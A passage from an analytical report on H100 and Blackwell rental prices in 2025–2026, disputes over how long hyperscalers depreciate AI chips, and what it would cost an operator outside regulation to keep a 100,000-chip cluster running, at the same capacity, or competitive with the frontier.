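| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

The composite combines many kinds of price and gives extra weight to hyperscalers. From late 2023 to October 2025 it fell 57 percent, while the middle of the contract range fell 43 percent, to $1.70. Measuring the H100's decline from 2023 list prices therefore exaggerates how fast it lost value.

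One-year contract prices then rose from $1.70 to $2.35 by March 2026, while the composite slipped slightly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains why advertised prices react slowly. Cloud companies usually keep their on-demand price fixed for months while the share of chips rented rises and falls. In February 2026, on-demand H100s sold out. Most business takes place under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, so indices based on advertised prices can miss it.

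Other trackers measure different parts of the market. Short-term rentals hit a low of 2.13 to 2.85 dollars in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures that draw on Silicon Data, a price-tracking company. The trading platform Ornn reported an H100 rent of 3.28 dollars on September 7, 2026, up 22 percent in a month, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals from neoclouds stood at 2.74 dollars, while the median advertised price was 3.53. A gap that large between two H100 prices may reflect the contract or the seller rather than a change in the market.

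Before late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall considerably as Blackwell chips arrived. A year later, an H100 rented for about 3 dollars an hour, close to the price of a one-year contract in 2023.

### The shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal to a surge in demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and models that anyone can download and run. Rising hardware prices also limited supply. Some kinds of memory were on course to cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left more customers competing for old chips.

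By early 2026, even 64 H100s were hard to find. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, and a few committed until 2028. SemiAnalysis argues that the H100 can still offer the best value for training some models, so some of these customers may have preferred H100s to newer chips.

Older chips gained less from the shortage. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median advertised rent in Sarı's index rose from 2.12 to 5.45 dollars for the newest group of chips and from 1.35 to 1.60 dollars for chips from 2020 to 2023. For still older chips, it fell from 1.77 to 1.06 dollars. The listings change from month to month, but a 40 percent fall during a shortage suggests that chips can become too old for buyers to treat them as substitutes for newer ones.

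For an operator outside regulation, a shortage makes the existing cluster more valuable but the next one more expensive.

### Falling rents in November 2026

At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Rents under multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to a summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The head of the AI company Featherless AI said the company had secured Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20 percent below October's average.

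SemiAnalysis found a smaller fall of 10 percent in November contract rents for the B300 and GB300, the first monthly drop on record for most contract lengths, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centers, had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from 15 dollars or more to between 10 and 12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its largest customers already paid about that much, so the cut mostly removed a premium paid by smaller tenants.

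Parekh also reports that the AI developer Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 for about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. Anthropic presumably has better uses for its money, but SpaceX expects other customers to pay several times the chips' cash cost. So the H200's economic life is much shorter for a frontier AI company than for the market as a whole.

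EconoTimes reported that in the week to November 28, rents rose by 2.1 percent for the H100, 4.7 percent for the B200 and 14.7 percent for the H200, but fell by 5.7 percent for the B300. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said rents were falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs with slower networks, and still rising for large, well-connected ones. Musk has an interest in high rents, but SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s, and wanted only chips that were already running.

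Delivery dates may explain much of the conflict. Buyers could already reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027, according to 华尔街见闻, while chips for immediate use were still scarce. If buyers and sellers expect the shortage to end soon, that would explain falling prices for future capacity and rising prices for current capacity.

Supply is likely to grow. JPMorgan forecast in June that chipmakers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts of capacity, and an Nvidia program with smaller cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts. SemiAnalysis sees no weakening of demand in the November figures. But Cailian Press (财联社) also cites higher borrowing costs and data center construction delays as reasons for weaker orders. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to offload rented servers.

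A new American rule that stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers freed another 300 megawatts. The rule increases the supply for everyone else and reduces what Chinese companies can rent, so old chips inside China should become more valuable as American rents fall.

So far, rents have fallen mostly for the newest chips. If they keep falling, rents for older chips will fall too. At the late November prices of $10.85 for a B300 and $2.95 for an H100, a tenant would choose the B300 for any job it did more than 3.7 times as fast as the H100. If the B300's rent halved, that threshold would drop to 1.8, and owners of H100s would have to cut their prices or lose tenants.

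### Three years or longer

Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, argued in April 2026 that AI hardware loses its value in about three years. According to figures in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), an H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137 percent, but loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of minus 34 percent. Brightman blames the decline on each new generation's large gains in computing per watt, which matter most to companies that are short of power.

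His test is stricter than the retirement rule, because he counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of the purchase price. A chip can fail that test and still be worth running, because the purchase price has already been spent. His percentages imply that the investment in the chip was about 26,300 dollars in the second year and 12,900 in the fourth. If those are its remaining book values, he deducts about 6,700 dollars a year for depreciation. Without that deduction, the fourth-year loss becomes a gain of about 2,300 dollars.

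The second-year profit also looks too high for most owners. It equals more than 4 dollars for every hour of the year, while one-year contracts brought in about 2 to 3 dollars an hour before costs. The fourth-year loss seems too pessimistic for 2026. At March's contract price of 2.35 dollars an hour, an H100 in constant use takes in about 20,600 dollars a year. If cash costs rise in proportion to power draw, the A100's cost implies about 70 cents an hour for the H100, or 6,100 dollars a year.

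Brightman also estimates that about two thirds of the hyperscalers' AI spending only maintains their existing capacity. That may be right as a measure of lost value, but most of the money must be going to growth. AI spending was about 250 billion dollars in 2024 and 650 billion in 2026, so replacing everything bought in 2024 at the same cost would take only 38 percent of the 2026 budget.

Nvidia takes the opposite view. In September, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the company's hardware a durable, productive asset in high demand among tenants, 정 reported. Ornn pointed out that H100 rents were rising, although under an ordinary depreciation model they would fall. SemiAnalysis concluded that higher rents extend the economic life of existing GPUs. All three have a commercial interest in the rental market or the chips, but the rents are real. However, those rents can't show how long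 an H100 would stay profitable if new chips were plentiful.

A rough projection helps to separate the shortage from the underlying trend. Suppose an H100's cash cost is 70 cents an hour and its rent falls in step with the 45 percent yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which means by 31 percent a year. The date when the rent no longer covers the cash cost then depends on the starting point:

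| Assumed path of H100 rents | Rent reaches 0.70 dollars | Years after launch (September 2022) | Years after a purchase in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage: steady fall from 1.70 in October 2025 | Early 2028 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Shortage ends: back to 1.70 by the end of 2027, then a steady fall | Spring 2030 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Steady fall from 2.95 in November 2026 | Late 2030 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

The first row is closest to a market without a shortage, and it supports the three-to-five-year claim for many buyers. H100 sales peaked in 2024, when the design was already two years old, so a typical owner would have had less than four years of profitable use. The shortage has probably added two years or more. A sudden increase in the supply of Vera Rubin chips could reduce that extra time, since prices tend to drop in steps. Companies that are short of power could also retire their H100s well before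 any of these dates.

The 2026 prices therefore show that a chip can keep some of its value beyond three to five years when supply is short. Chips may still become worthless within that time in a well-supplied market. An operator cut off from new chips faces a permanent shortage, so even the longest of these estimates may be too short in its case.

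## How large cloud companies account for chip life, and why it is disputed

Large cloud companies spread the cost of their AI servers over five or six years. Many people put a chip's economic life at three to five years, so some investors accuse the companies of overstating their profits. The dispute is relevant to estimating how often a cluster needs new chips, because company filings are among the few public records of how long owners expect to use their hardware. But the accounting life also reflects bookkeeping choices that have little to do with the chip.

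### One chip, three accounting lives

Suppose a company pays $40,000 for an H100 with its share of the server and network, as in the reference cluster. The chip brings in $15,000 a year after cash costs for six years and is then worthless. The company could spread the purchase price over three, five or six years:

| Accounting life | Yearly charge | Yearly profit while the charge lasts | Yearly profit afterwards | Profit over six years |
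|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,333 | $1,667 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 years | $8,000 | $7,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| 6 years | $6,667 | $8,333 | – | $50,000 |

The first year's profit is five times as large with a six-year life as with a three-year life. Yet in every row the company pays $40,000 at the start, collects $90,000 over six years and ends up $50,000 ahead.

A company can also revise the accounting life of a chip it already owns. It leaves past years as they are and spreads the remaining cost over the new remaining life, so a small extension can sharply cut the charges on old equipment. After four years on a five-year life, the chip in the example has $8,000 left to charge. Extending the life to 5.5 years spreads that $8,000 over 18 months instead of 12, which cuts the annual charge by a third, to $5,333.

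### Accounting lives since 2020

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that the filings have no separate line for GPUs. The filings give a useful life for servers, usually together with network equipment.

| Company | Changes to server life since 2020 | Life in a recent annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 years (2020), 4 to 5 (2022), 5 to 6 (2024), 6 to 5 for part of the equipment (2025) | 5–6 years (2025) |
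| Microsoft | 3 to 4 years (July 2020), 4 to 6 (July 2022) | 2–6 years (fiscal 2026) |
| Alphabet | 3 to 4 years (2021), 4 to 6 (2023) | Generally 6 years (2025) |
| Meta | 4–5 years until 2024, then 5.5 for most equipment (2025) | 5–5.5 years (2025) |
| Oracle | 4 to 5 years (June 2022), 5 to 6 (June 2024) | 6 years (fiscal 2025) |
| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years (2023) | 6 years (2025) |

Each extension raised reported profit. Amazon's move from five to six years cut its 2024 depreciation by $3.2 billion and added $2.5 billion to net income, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Clapham (2025) noted in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* that Oracle, a much smaller cloud company, gained $573 million from the same change.

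Most of these decisions were probably not about GPUs. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, argues that the companies set longer lives for data centers that often contained mainly general-purpose processors, then kept those lives as GPUs made up more of the equipment. If so, a six-year life in 2026 is weak evidence that anyone studied GPUs and found they last six years.

### Amazon and Meta move in opposite directions

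Amazon reversed course within a year of its last extension. In the fourth quarter of 2024, it completed a new study of its equipment and decided to retire some servers and network equipment early. It recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges for that quarter and expected a further $600 million in 2025. It also cut the accounting life of some other equipment from six years to five, starting January 1, 2025. Amazon attributed both decisions to faster technological development, particularly in AI and machine learning.

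The shorter life added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025 and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion, according to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. The extra charge grew from $217 million in the first quarter to $392 million in the third as the company bought more of the affected equipment.

Amazon did not say how much equipment it had moved to a five-year life, but the increase in its depreciation charge gives a rough upper limit. Each dollar of equipment moved from six years to five adds at least a thirtieth of a dollar (1/5 − 1/6) to the yearly charge. An extra $1.4 billion therefore corresponds to at most $42 billion of equipment, averaged over the year. The original cost of all Amazon's servers and network equipment rose from $113 billion to $172 billion during 2025, according to edgar.tools (2026), so the shorter life probably applied to less than a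 third of this equipment.

Meta extended the accounting life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years on the same day that Amazon shortened the life of some of its own. The change reduced Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Clapham found it odd that Meta gained so much from an extension of about six months when Amazon, with more equipment, lost so little from a cut of a full year. One reason is that Amazon's change covered only some of its equipment. Another may be that extensions have the largest effect on old equipment, as in the example of the four-year-old chip.

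Amazon now depreciates the affected equipment over five years and Meta over 5.5, a difference of only six months, though critics often cite the two companies as proof that managers pick whatever number suits them.

Amazon's early retirements are better evidence about hardware than either change in accounting life, because they show what the company did with its machines. But Amazon didn't say what it had retired. The head of its cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. If that is right, the retired equipment was something else, perhaps older servers whose space and power Amazon wanted for AI.

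### Burry's accusation

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, brought the subject to wide attention in November 2025. He accused the hyperscalers of boosting earnings by extending the useful lives they assign to their computing equipment, and called the practice one of the more common frauds of the modern era. He argued that Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that their real economic life is two to three years. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its earnings by about 27 percent and Meta by about 21 percent.

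If Burry is right about chip life, his total is now too low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect capital spending of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Kshirsagar cites a McKinsey projection that about 60 percent of spending on AI infrastructure will go to computing hardware. At that share, the four companies would buy about $440 billion of hardware in 2026. The yearly depreciation charge on it would be $146 billion with a three-year life and $73 billion with a six-year life. By the end of 2028, when the hardware would have been in service for an average of two and a half years, the difference would total about $180 billion for that one year's purchases alone. The estimate is crude, since Amazon also spends capital on warehouses and some equipment won't start work until later.

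Burry's premise is harder to defend than his arithmetic. Six years after its launch, the A100 still earned well over its cash cost.

How much depreciation is understated also depends on how fast purchases grow. If a company buys the same amount of hardware every year, its yearly depreciation eventually equals its yearly purchases, whether it charges a third of each of the last three years' purchases or a sixth of each of the last six. But if purchases grow by 50 percent a year, the charge is 54 percent higher with a three-year life than with a six-year one. At 75 percent growth, it is 69 percent higher. Burry's numbers are large mainly because the companies are expanding so fast, and much of the gap would close if they stopped expanding.

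### Nvidia's reply and the accounting rules

Nvidia responded in a memo to Wall Street analysts, rejecting comparisons with accounting frauds such as Enron. The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) reported Nvidia's argument that its customers depreciate the hardware over four to six years based on how long it has actually lasted and how much they use it. This argument is partly circular, because the customers' choice of accounting life is what is in dispute. Their records of actual use would do more to settle the dispute, but they have published little of that data.

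Nvidia's finance chief also pointed to A100s that were still running at full utilization. Burry replied that a chip can be in use without being profitable. He was right, because even a fully rented chip may never earn back its purchase price.

The H100 was close to that position when he wrote. At October 2025's contract price of $1.70 an hour and a cash cost of 70 cents, an H100 in constant use would have earned about $8,800 a year. That covers the $6,667 yearly charge on a six-year life, but leaves little return on $40,000, and is well below the $13,333 charge on a three-year life. At March 2026's price of $2.35, it would have earned about $14,500, enough to cover either charge. The same accounting policy can therefore look reckless or cautious within six months as rental prices change.

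Under US accounting rules, assigning chips a long useful life is not in itself fraud. Usvyatsky explains that a useful life is management's estimate of how long that particular company will benefit from the equipment. Any change needs the auditors' acceptance and applies only to future charges. The original estimate counts as an error only if it was unreasonable when the company made it or if the company broke the rules. Usvyatsky nevertheless expected companies with six-year lives to follow Amazon and shorten the lives of their GPUs. Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft had done so in its latest annual report, and some smaller companies were still lengthening equipment lives. Fastly, which speeds up website delivery, extended its equipment life from five years to six, according to Hudson Labs.

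Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, also thinks the lives are reasonable and points out that resale value narrows the difference between the yearly charges for shorter and longer lives. A company that plans to sell a $40,000 chip after three years should charge only the value it expects to lose. If it expects to get $16,000 back, the yearly charge is $8,000 instead of $13,333. With a six-year life and no resale value, the yearly charge is $6,667.

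Cooper worries more about a difference between American and international rules. International rules, unlike American ones, require companies to depreciate each major part of an asset over its own life. Suppose $30,000 of the $40,000 pays for an accelerator that lasts four years, and $10,000 pays for other parts that last twelve. The average life, weighted by cost, is exactly six years, so a six-year schedule looks fair even though the accelerator lasts only four. Depreciation for each of the first four years would be $8,333 on separate schedules, but only $6,667 on the combined one.

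### Can old chips find new buyers?

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, had raised the question a month before Burry, with competition between AI companies in mind. He argued that chips last one to three years, so depreciating them over five or six roughly halves the cost companies report. He estimated that Microsoft would record about $6.5 billion a year in depreciation on hardware that costs $13 billion a year to replace. He thought this would let large companies and their AI partners sell AI cheaply for three to six years, long enough to lock in customers before the true cost appeared in the accounts.

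A longer depreciation schedule gives Microsoft no extra cash, however, because it pays for the chips when it buys them. It could also sell at a loss regardless of what its books recorded. The longer schedule helps only if investors take the reported profit at face value and therefore supply cheaper capital. Sophisticated investors can adjust for the schedule themselves, as Burry did, though perhaps not all do.

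Nvidia responded to questions about chip life by saying that old chips are put to new uses. A chip might first train frontier models, then run finished models for customers, and later do general scientific computing. In a December 2025 note for Princeton CITP, Kshirsagar accepted this logic but set three conditions for it to justify a five- or six-year life.

Kshirsagar's first condition was that used chips have enough buyers. Nvidia's data-center sales exceeded $115 billion a year, and he doubted that the used market could absorb so much hardware, particularly because buyers also need power, cooling and expertise. He next asked whether new chips would arrive faster than buyers could take the old ones. When Tesla cut its new-car prices, the value of used Teslas fell by 25 to 30 percent a year, and a better chip at the same price has a similar effect on older chips. His last condition was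 that old chips still earn healthy rents. In mid-December 2025, the H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour and the A100 for $1.35, which he took to be little more than their running costs.

The rental test has since produced evidence against his view. Those rents were already about three times the likely cash costs, and H100 rents then rose during 2026. His doubts about the number of buyers and the pace of new supply remain untested, because the chip shortage makes old chips easy to sell.

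Few large owners need to sell their chips. A hyperscaler can reassign them to lighter work in its own data centers. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026), racks rarely move after installation, and the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two other cloud companies bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. The rent those chips can earn in their next contract therefore matters more than their resale price.

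### Early income and fast growth

Zeoli thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. He accepts a six-year life but objects to spreading the cost evenly over it, because a chip earns most of its money early. His example is an H100 bought for $40,000 in the second half of 2023. The owner rents it out 70 percent of the time at each year's short-term prices and pays 40 cents an hour in cash costs. Zeoli assumes a rent of $2.35 an hour for the last three of the six years.

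His alternative to straight-line depreciation is a textbook method called sum-of-years-digits, which puts more of the cost in the early years. For a purchase price C and a life of L years, the charge in year k is

C × (L − k + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + L).

With a six-year life, the digits from 1 to 6 add up to 21. The owner therefore charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. Applied to Zeoli's example, the two methods give:

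| Year | Cash earned | Straight-line charge | Profit | Sum-of-years-digits charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | $25,800 | $11,400 | $21,100 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $11,100 | $9,500 | $8,300 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | $8,000 | $7,600 | $7,100 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $5,700 | $6,300 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $3,800 | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $1,900 | $10,100 |

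The chip earns half of its six-year revenue in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation charges only a third of its cost in that time. Profit calculated this way falls by four fifths between the first year and the fourth, even though the chip works as well as before.

Zeoli says that sum-of-years-digits depreciation closely follows the cash a chip generates, but the improvement is modest. The method fits better in the first year, then charges so little in years five and six that profit rises again while the chip's income is flat.

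The early income in the example also depends on short-term prices, which were far above contract prices in 2023. At the midpoint of the one-year contract price range that SemiAnalysis reported, the same chip would have earned about $15,800 in its first year, $9,800 in its second, $8,000 in its third and $12,000 in its fourth. Straight-line depreciation fits that pattern fairly well. Zeoli's criticism therefore applies best to companies that rented out chips at short-term prices during the 2023 shortage.

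For a whole fleet, the effect depends on growth, as it does in Burry's argument. If the number of chips grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of them are in their first two years, when a chip in Zeoli's example earns the most. Straight-line depreciation then equals 31 percent of the fleet's cash earnings. If growth stops, the share rises to 40 percent, even though the chips themselves are no different. Under sum-of-years-digits depreciation, the share stays at 40 to 41 percent at any growth rate. Zeoli concludes that fast growth adds about ten percentage points to profit margins, which will disappear when growth ends.

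Using contract prices instead of short-term ones shrinks the effect to about three points, as the share would rise from 55 to 58 percent. But the companies are growing fast enough for the effect to matter. Fitzgerald calculated that the four largest spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

Companies also start depreciating equipment only when it enters service. At the end of 2025, Amazon had $71.7 billion of unfinished construction on its books, and Meta had $50.5 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. At Amazon's cloud business, depreciation on equipment already in service rose from 11 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 19 percent two years later, according to Hudson Labs. The unit's operating margin stayed near 38 percent, so other costs must have fallen as a share of sales.

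### Rebuilding Meta's fleet from public data

Much of the dispute persists because companies don't publish the ages of their chips. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, November 2026) reconstructs Meta's chip fleet from public data and provides its assumptions in an open spreadsheet. Rajgopal chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals, and because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its accounts easier to interpret.

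Meta's accounts alone give only a rough idea of the fleet's age. The original cost of its servers and network equipment rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion during 2025, so at least 30 percent of the equipment, by cost, was less than a year old at the end of the year. Reconstructing the fleet by chip type and year of purchase lets an outsider estimate the age of the accelerators, recalculate depreciation for different lives, and estimate what the same computing power would cost today.

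Even a perfect inventory of Meta's chips would leave their economic life uncertain, because it couldn't establish what the chips earn. Meta uses them to rank advertisements and train models, and the income from that work also depends on its engineers, data and users. Rajgopal notes that only insiders can see a chip's value in use, meaning what it contributes to its owner's own business.

He also separates three questions that the public dispute tends to merge: whether a company spreads its costs over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep its position, and whether the investment earns more than its funding costs. The fact that old chips still work doesn't settle any of these questions. A company's decision to replace chips quickly also doesn't prove that the old ones had lost their value.

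Write-downs are a limited check on how companies account for chip life. American rules require a company to write equipment down if its book value exceeds the total cash the company expects from using and eventually selling it. But companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so profitable new chips can prevent a write-down of unprofitable old ones.

### What carries over to a cluster outside regulation

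Depreciation spreads the cost of chips already bought over several years of accounts and doesn't set aside money to replace them. The owner of the reference cluster could charge $667 million a year over six years or $1.33 billion a year over three, but would have spent the same $4 billion either way. An operator outside regulation may not publish accounts at all. Burry's $176 billion and Zeoli's ten points of margin concern the reported profits of fast-growing companies, so they aren't evidence that an illicit cluster would need new chips sooner.

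The evidence on rents and retirements applies to clusters outside regulation, but Amazon retired equipment early when it could buy replacements freely. An operator who pays a large black-market premium may have to pay more to replace the same computing power than it originally cost, which would give the operator good reason to keep chips that Amazon would discard.

The accounting dispute makes it easy to overlook that when an operator buys a cluster in a single purchase, all its chips age together. If the operator wants to replace them after five years, it must pay for all the replacements at once, with no revenue from newer chips in the cluster to cover the bill. A hyperscaler buys chips every year, so its old ones come up for replacement gradually, and in a period of fast growth they make up only a small part of its fleet.

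## What it costs to keep a cluster running, level or competitive

How much an owner has to spend on new chips depends on what the cluster has to do. Just keeping the reference cluster running means replacing the chips that fail, which costs about $40 million to $360 million a year. Getting the same computing power from up-to-date chips after three years would cost about $1.3 billion, a third of the original price. Keeping a constant share of the frontier's computing power would cost $3 billion to $6 billion in the first year, and that cost would grow by about half or more every year after that.

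### Replacing only what fails

At an attrition rate of 1 percent, which is realistic for a well-run site, the yearly bill is

100,000 × 0.01 × $40,000 = $40 million.

At a 9 percent failure rate, which is plausible only for ageing chips in poor conditions, replacing the failed chips costs $360 million. Both figures are high because the $40,000 per chip includes a share of the server and network, which usually survive when a chip fails. Repairing half of the failed chips at $4,000 each would cut the $360 million to $198 million.

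Running the cluster costs more than either. Power, space and staff for an H100 cost an estimated 70 cents an hour, as calculated earlier, or about $613 million a year for 100,000 chips. Replacing chips at a 1 percent attrition rate adds only 7 percent to that.

Buying five years of spares in advance would be a minor expense at 1 percent attrition ($200 million), but not at 9 percent ($1.8 billion).

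An owner who only wants to keep an H100 cluster running gains little from better chips, because a spare for an H100 server generally has to be another H100. The price of used H100s matters more, and it should fall when large companies start to retire theirs.

### The annual capital charge

An owner who plans to renew the whole cluster needs to recover its cost before the chips stop being useful. The annual capital charge is the equal yearly sum that repays the purchase, with the required return, over the chips' life:

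A = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

Here P is the purchase price, r is the yearly return that investors or lenders require, and n is the life in years. The formula comes from setting P equal to today's value of n yearly payments of A, where a payment k years away is worth A/(1 + r)^k.

For the $4 billion reference cluster, the charge in billions of dollars a year is:

| Required return | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years | Chips last forever |
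|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 2.05 | 1.36 | 1.00 |

Unlike straight-line depreciation, the charge includes the cost of tying up money, so the last column isn't zero when investors want a return. At a 25 percent return, an owner would have to earn $1 billion a year even from chips that never aged, about half the charge on chips that last three years. When investors want a higher return, short chip life accounts for a smaller share of the charge. Doubling the life from three years to six cuts the charge by 43 percent at a 10 percent return, but by only 34 percent at 25 percent.

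Dividing these charges by the cluster's 876 million chip-hours a year and adding the 70 cents of cash cost gives the hourly rent needed to cover them. At a 10 percent return, an H100 has to rent for $2.54 an hour if it lasts three years and $1.75 if it lasts six. At 25 percent, the rents are $3.04 and $2.25. The late November 2026 rent of $2.95 would cover all of these except $3.04, as long as every chip stayed rented and the price held for the chip's whole life. The October 2025 contract price of $1.70 would have covered none of them.

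### Why a same-size renewal costs less than the first build

The capital charge applies to chips at their original price, but the next set should be cheaper. Performance per dollar has improved by about 45 percent a year since 2023, before adjusting for inflation. If that continues, buying the reference cluster's computing power again after t years costs

$4 billion / 1.45^t,

or $1.31 billion after three years, $620 million after five and $430 million after six. At a 10 percent return, the capital charge on a second cluster bought after three years and used for another three would be $530 million a year, down from $1.61 billion.

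If the owner renews the cluster every three years forever, keeping its computing power constant, the renewals cost $1.31 billion, then $430 million, then $141 million and so on, for a total of $1.95 billion at market prices. That is less than half the price of the first cluster.

The trend is unlikely to hold forever, but a slowdown in the next few years would matter much more than a later one, because the first few renewals make up nearly all of the total. If the trend slowed to 6 percent a year, its rate when the H100 dominated sales, the first renewal would cost $3.4 billion. The timing of chip generations also matters, since an owner can get a bad deal one year and a good one the next. With Blackwell GB300s at their late-2025 price, the renewal would cost about $1.7 billion.

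If an operator paid the market price for its first cluster and three times the market price for its second, the premium would cancel almost exactly three years of progress. Even at market prices, only a private user keeps the full saving, because a company that rents out computing power also loses income as prices fall.

### Reusing the site

With a $2 billion site, the first build costs $6 billion. A renewal that reuses the site costs $1.31 billion, or 22 percent of the first build.

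Loans for Anthropic give another estimate of the site's share. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of Google's accelerators. They also lent $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of data center capacity, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The site therefore makes up roughly a quarter of the borrowing per gigawatt, compared with a third of the cost in the breakdown by Carpinelli and colleagues. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because loans rarely cover the full cost of a project.

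Newer chips also need less power for the same work. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, hardware that is three years newer would need 64 megawatts instead of the reference cluster's 175. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner would save $78 million a year, too little to justify a $1.31 billion purchase. If the power came from generators at 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner would save about $390 million a year and recover the purchase price in under three and a half years. An operator who hides a cluster off the grid may therefore have a stronger reason to replace its chips than a company with cheap power.

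However, the old site may lack the cooling or electrical equipment that new racks need. At $3 million per 72-GPU rack, a $1.7 billion renewal with Blackwell chips would buy about 570 racks. If the old building had only air cooling, new cooling at Carpinelli and colleagues' prices would add about $220 million, and replacing all the electrical equipment would add another $300 million. The total would be about $2.2 billion, still well below the cost of the original chips.

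### Keeping a share of the frontier

In September 2024, the largest AI data center in the world was Colossus 1, a Memphis site with 100,000 H100-equivalents built by Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX. By November 2026, the largest was its successor, Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Over those 26 months, the reference cluster would have gone from matching the largest data center to having less than 7 percent of the largest one's capacity, even if none of the cluster's chips had failed.

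Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.28-fold a year. Epoch AI also found that the hardware cost of the leading clusters has grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. The most expensive cluster cost about $200 million in June 2022 and over $7 billion in June 2025. If performance per dollar improves 1.45-fold a year, spending that grows 1.9-fold a year buys 2.755 times as much computing power each year.

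Construction plans suggest slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That would be 2.17-fold growth a year from Colossus 2's size in November 2026, though a company could still announce a larger site.

Suppose the owner of the reference cluster keeps all the old chips and buys enough new ones each year to hold the same share of the frontier. If the frontier grows g-fold a year, the bill in year t is

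$4 billion × (g − 1) × g^(t−1) / 1.45^t.

In billions of dollars, that gives:

| Yearly growth of the frontier (g) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.17, from planned sites | 3.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 2.755, from hardware costs since 2019 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 17.5 | 63 |
| 3.28, from record sites since 2024 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 32.2 | 165 |

These amounts assume a starting price of $40,000 per H100-equivalent. If the owner had started with GB300s at their late-2025 price, every amount would be a little under half as large, but the bill would grow at the same rate.

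Chip lifespan has little effect on the cost of staying competitive, which is the most expensive way to sustain a cluster. At 3.28-fold annual growth, chips more than three years old supply less than 3 percent of the cluster's computing power, so it hardly matters whether they still work. Even at 2.17-fold growth, they supply only about 10 percent. An owner who wants to stay competitive would face nearly the same expense if chips lasted forever, because the expense comes from the growth of the frontier, not from depreciation.

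The old site doesn't help much either, because a growing cluster soon needs more power than the site can supply. The record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, the reference cluster would grow from 175 megawatts to about 2.1 gigawatts in three years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, The Information reported. A gigawatt-scale site also takes about two years to build and would be very hard to hide.

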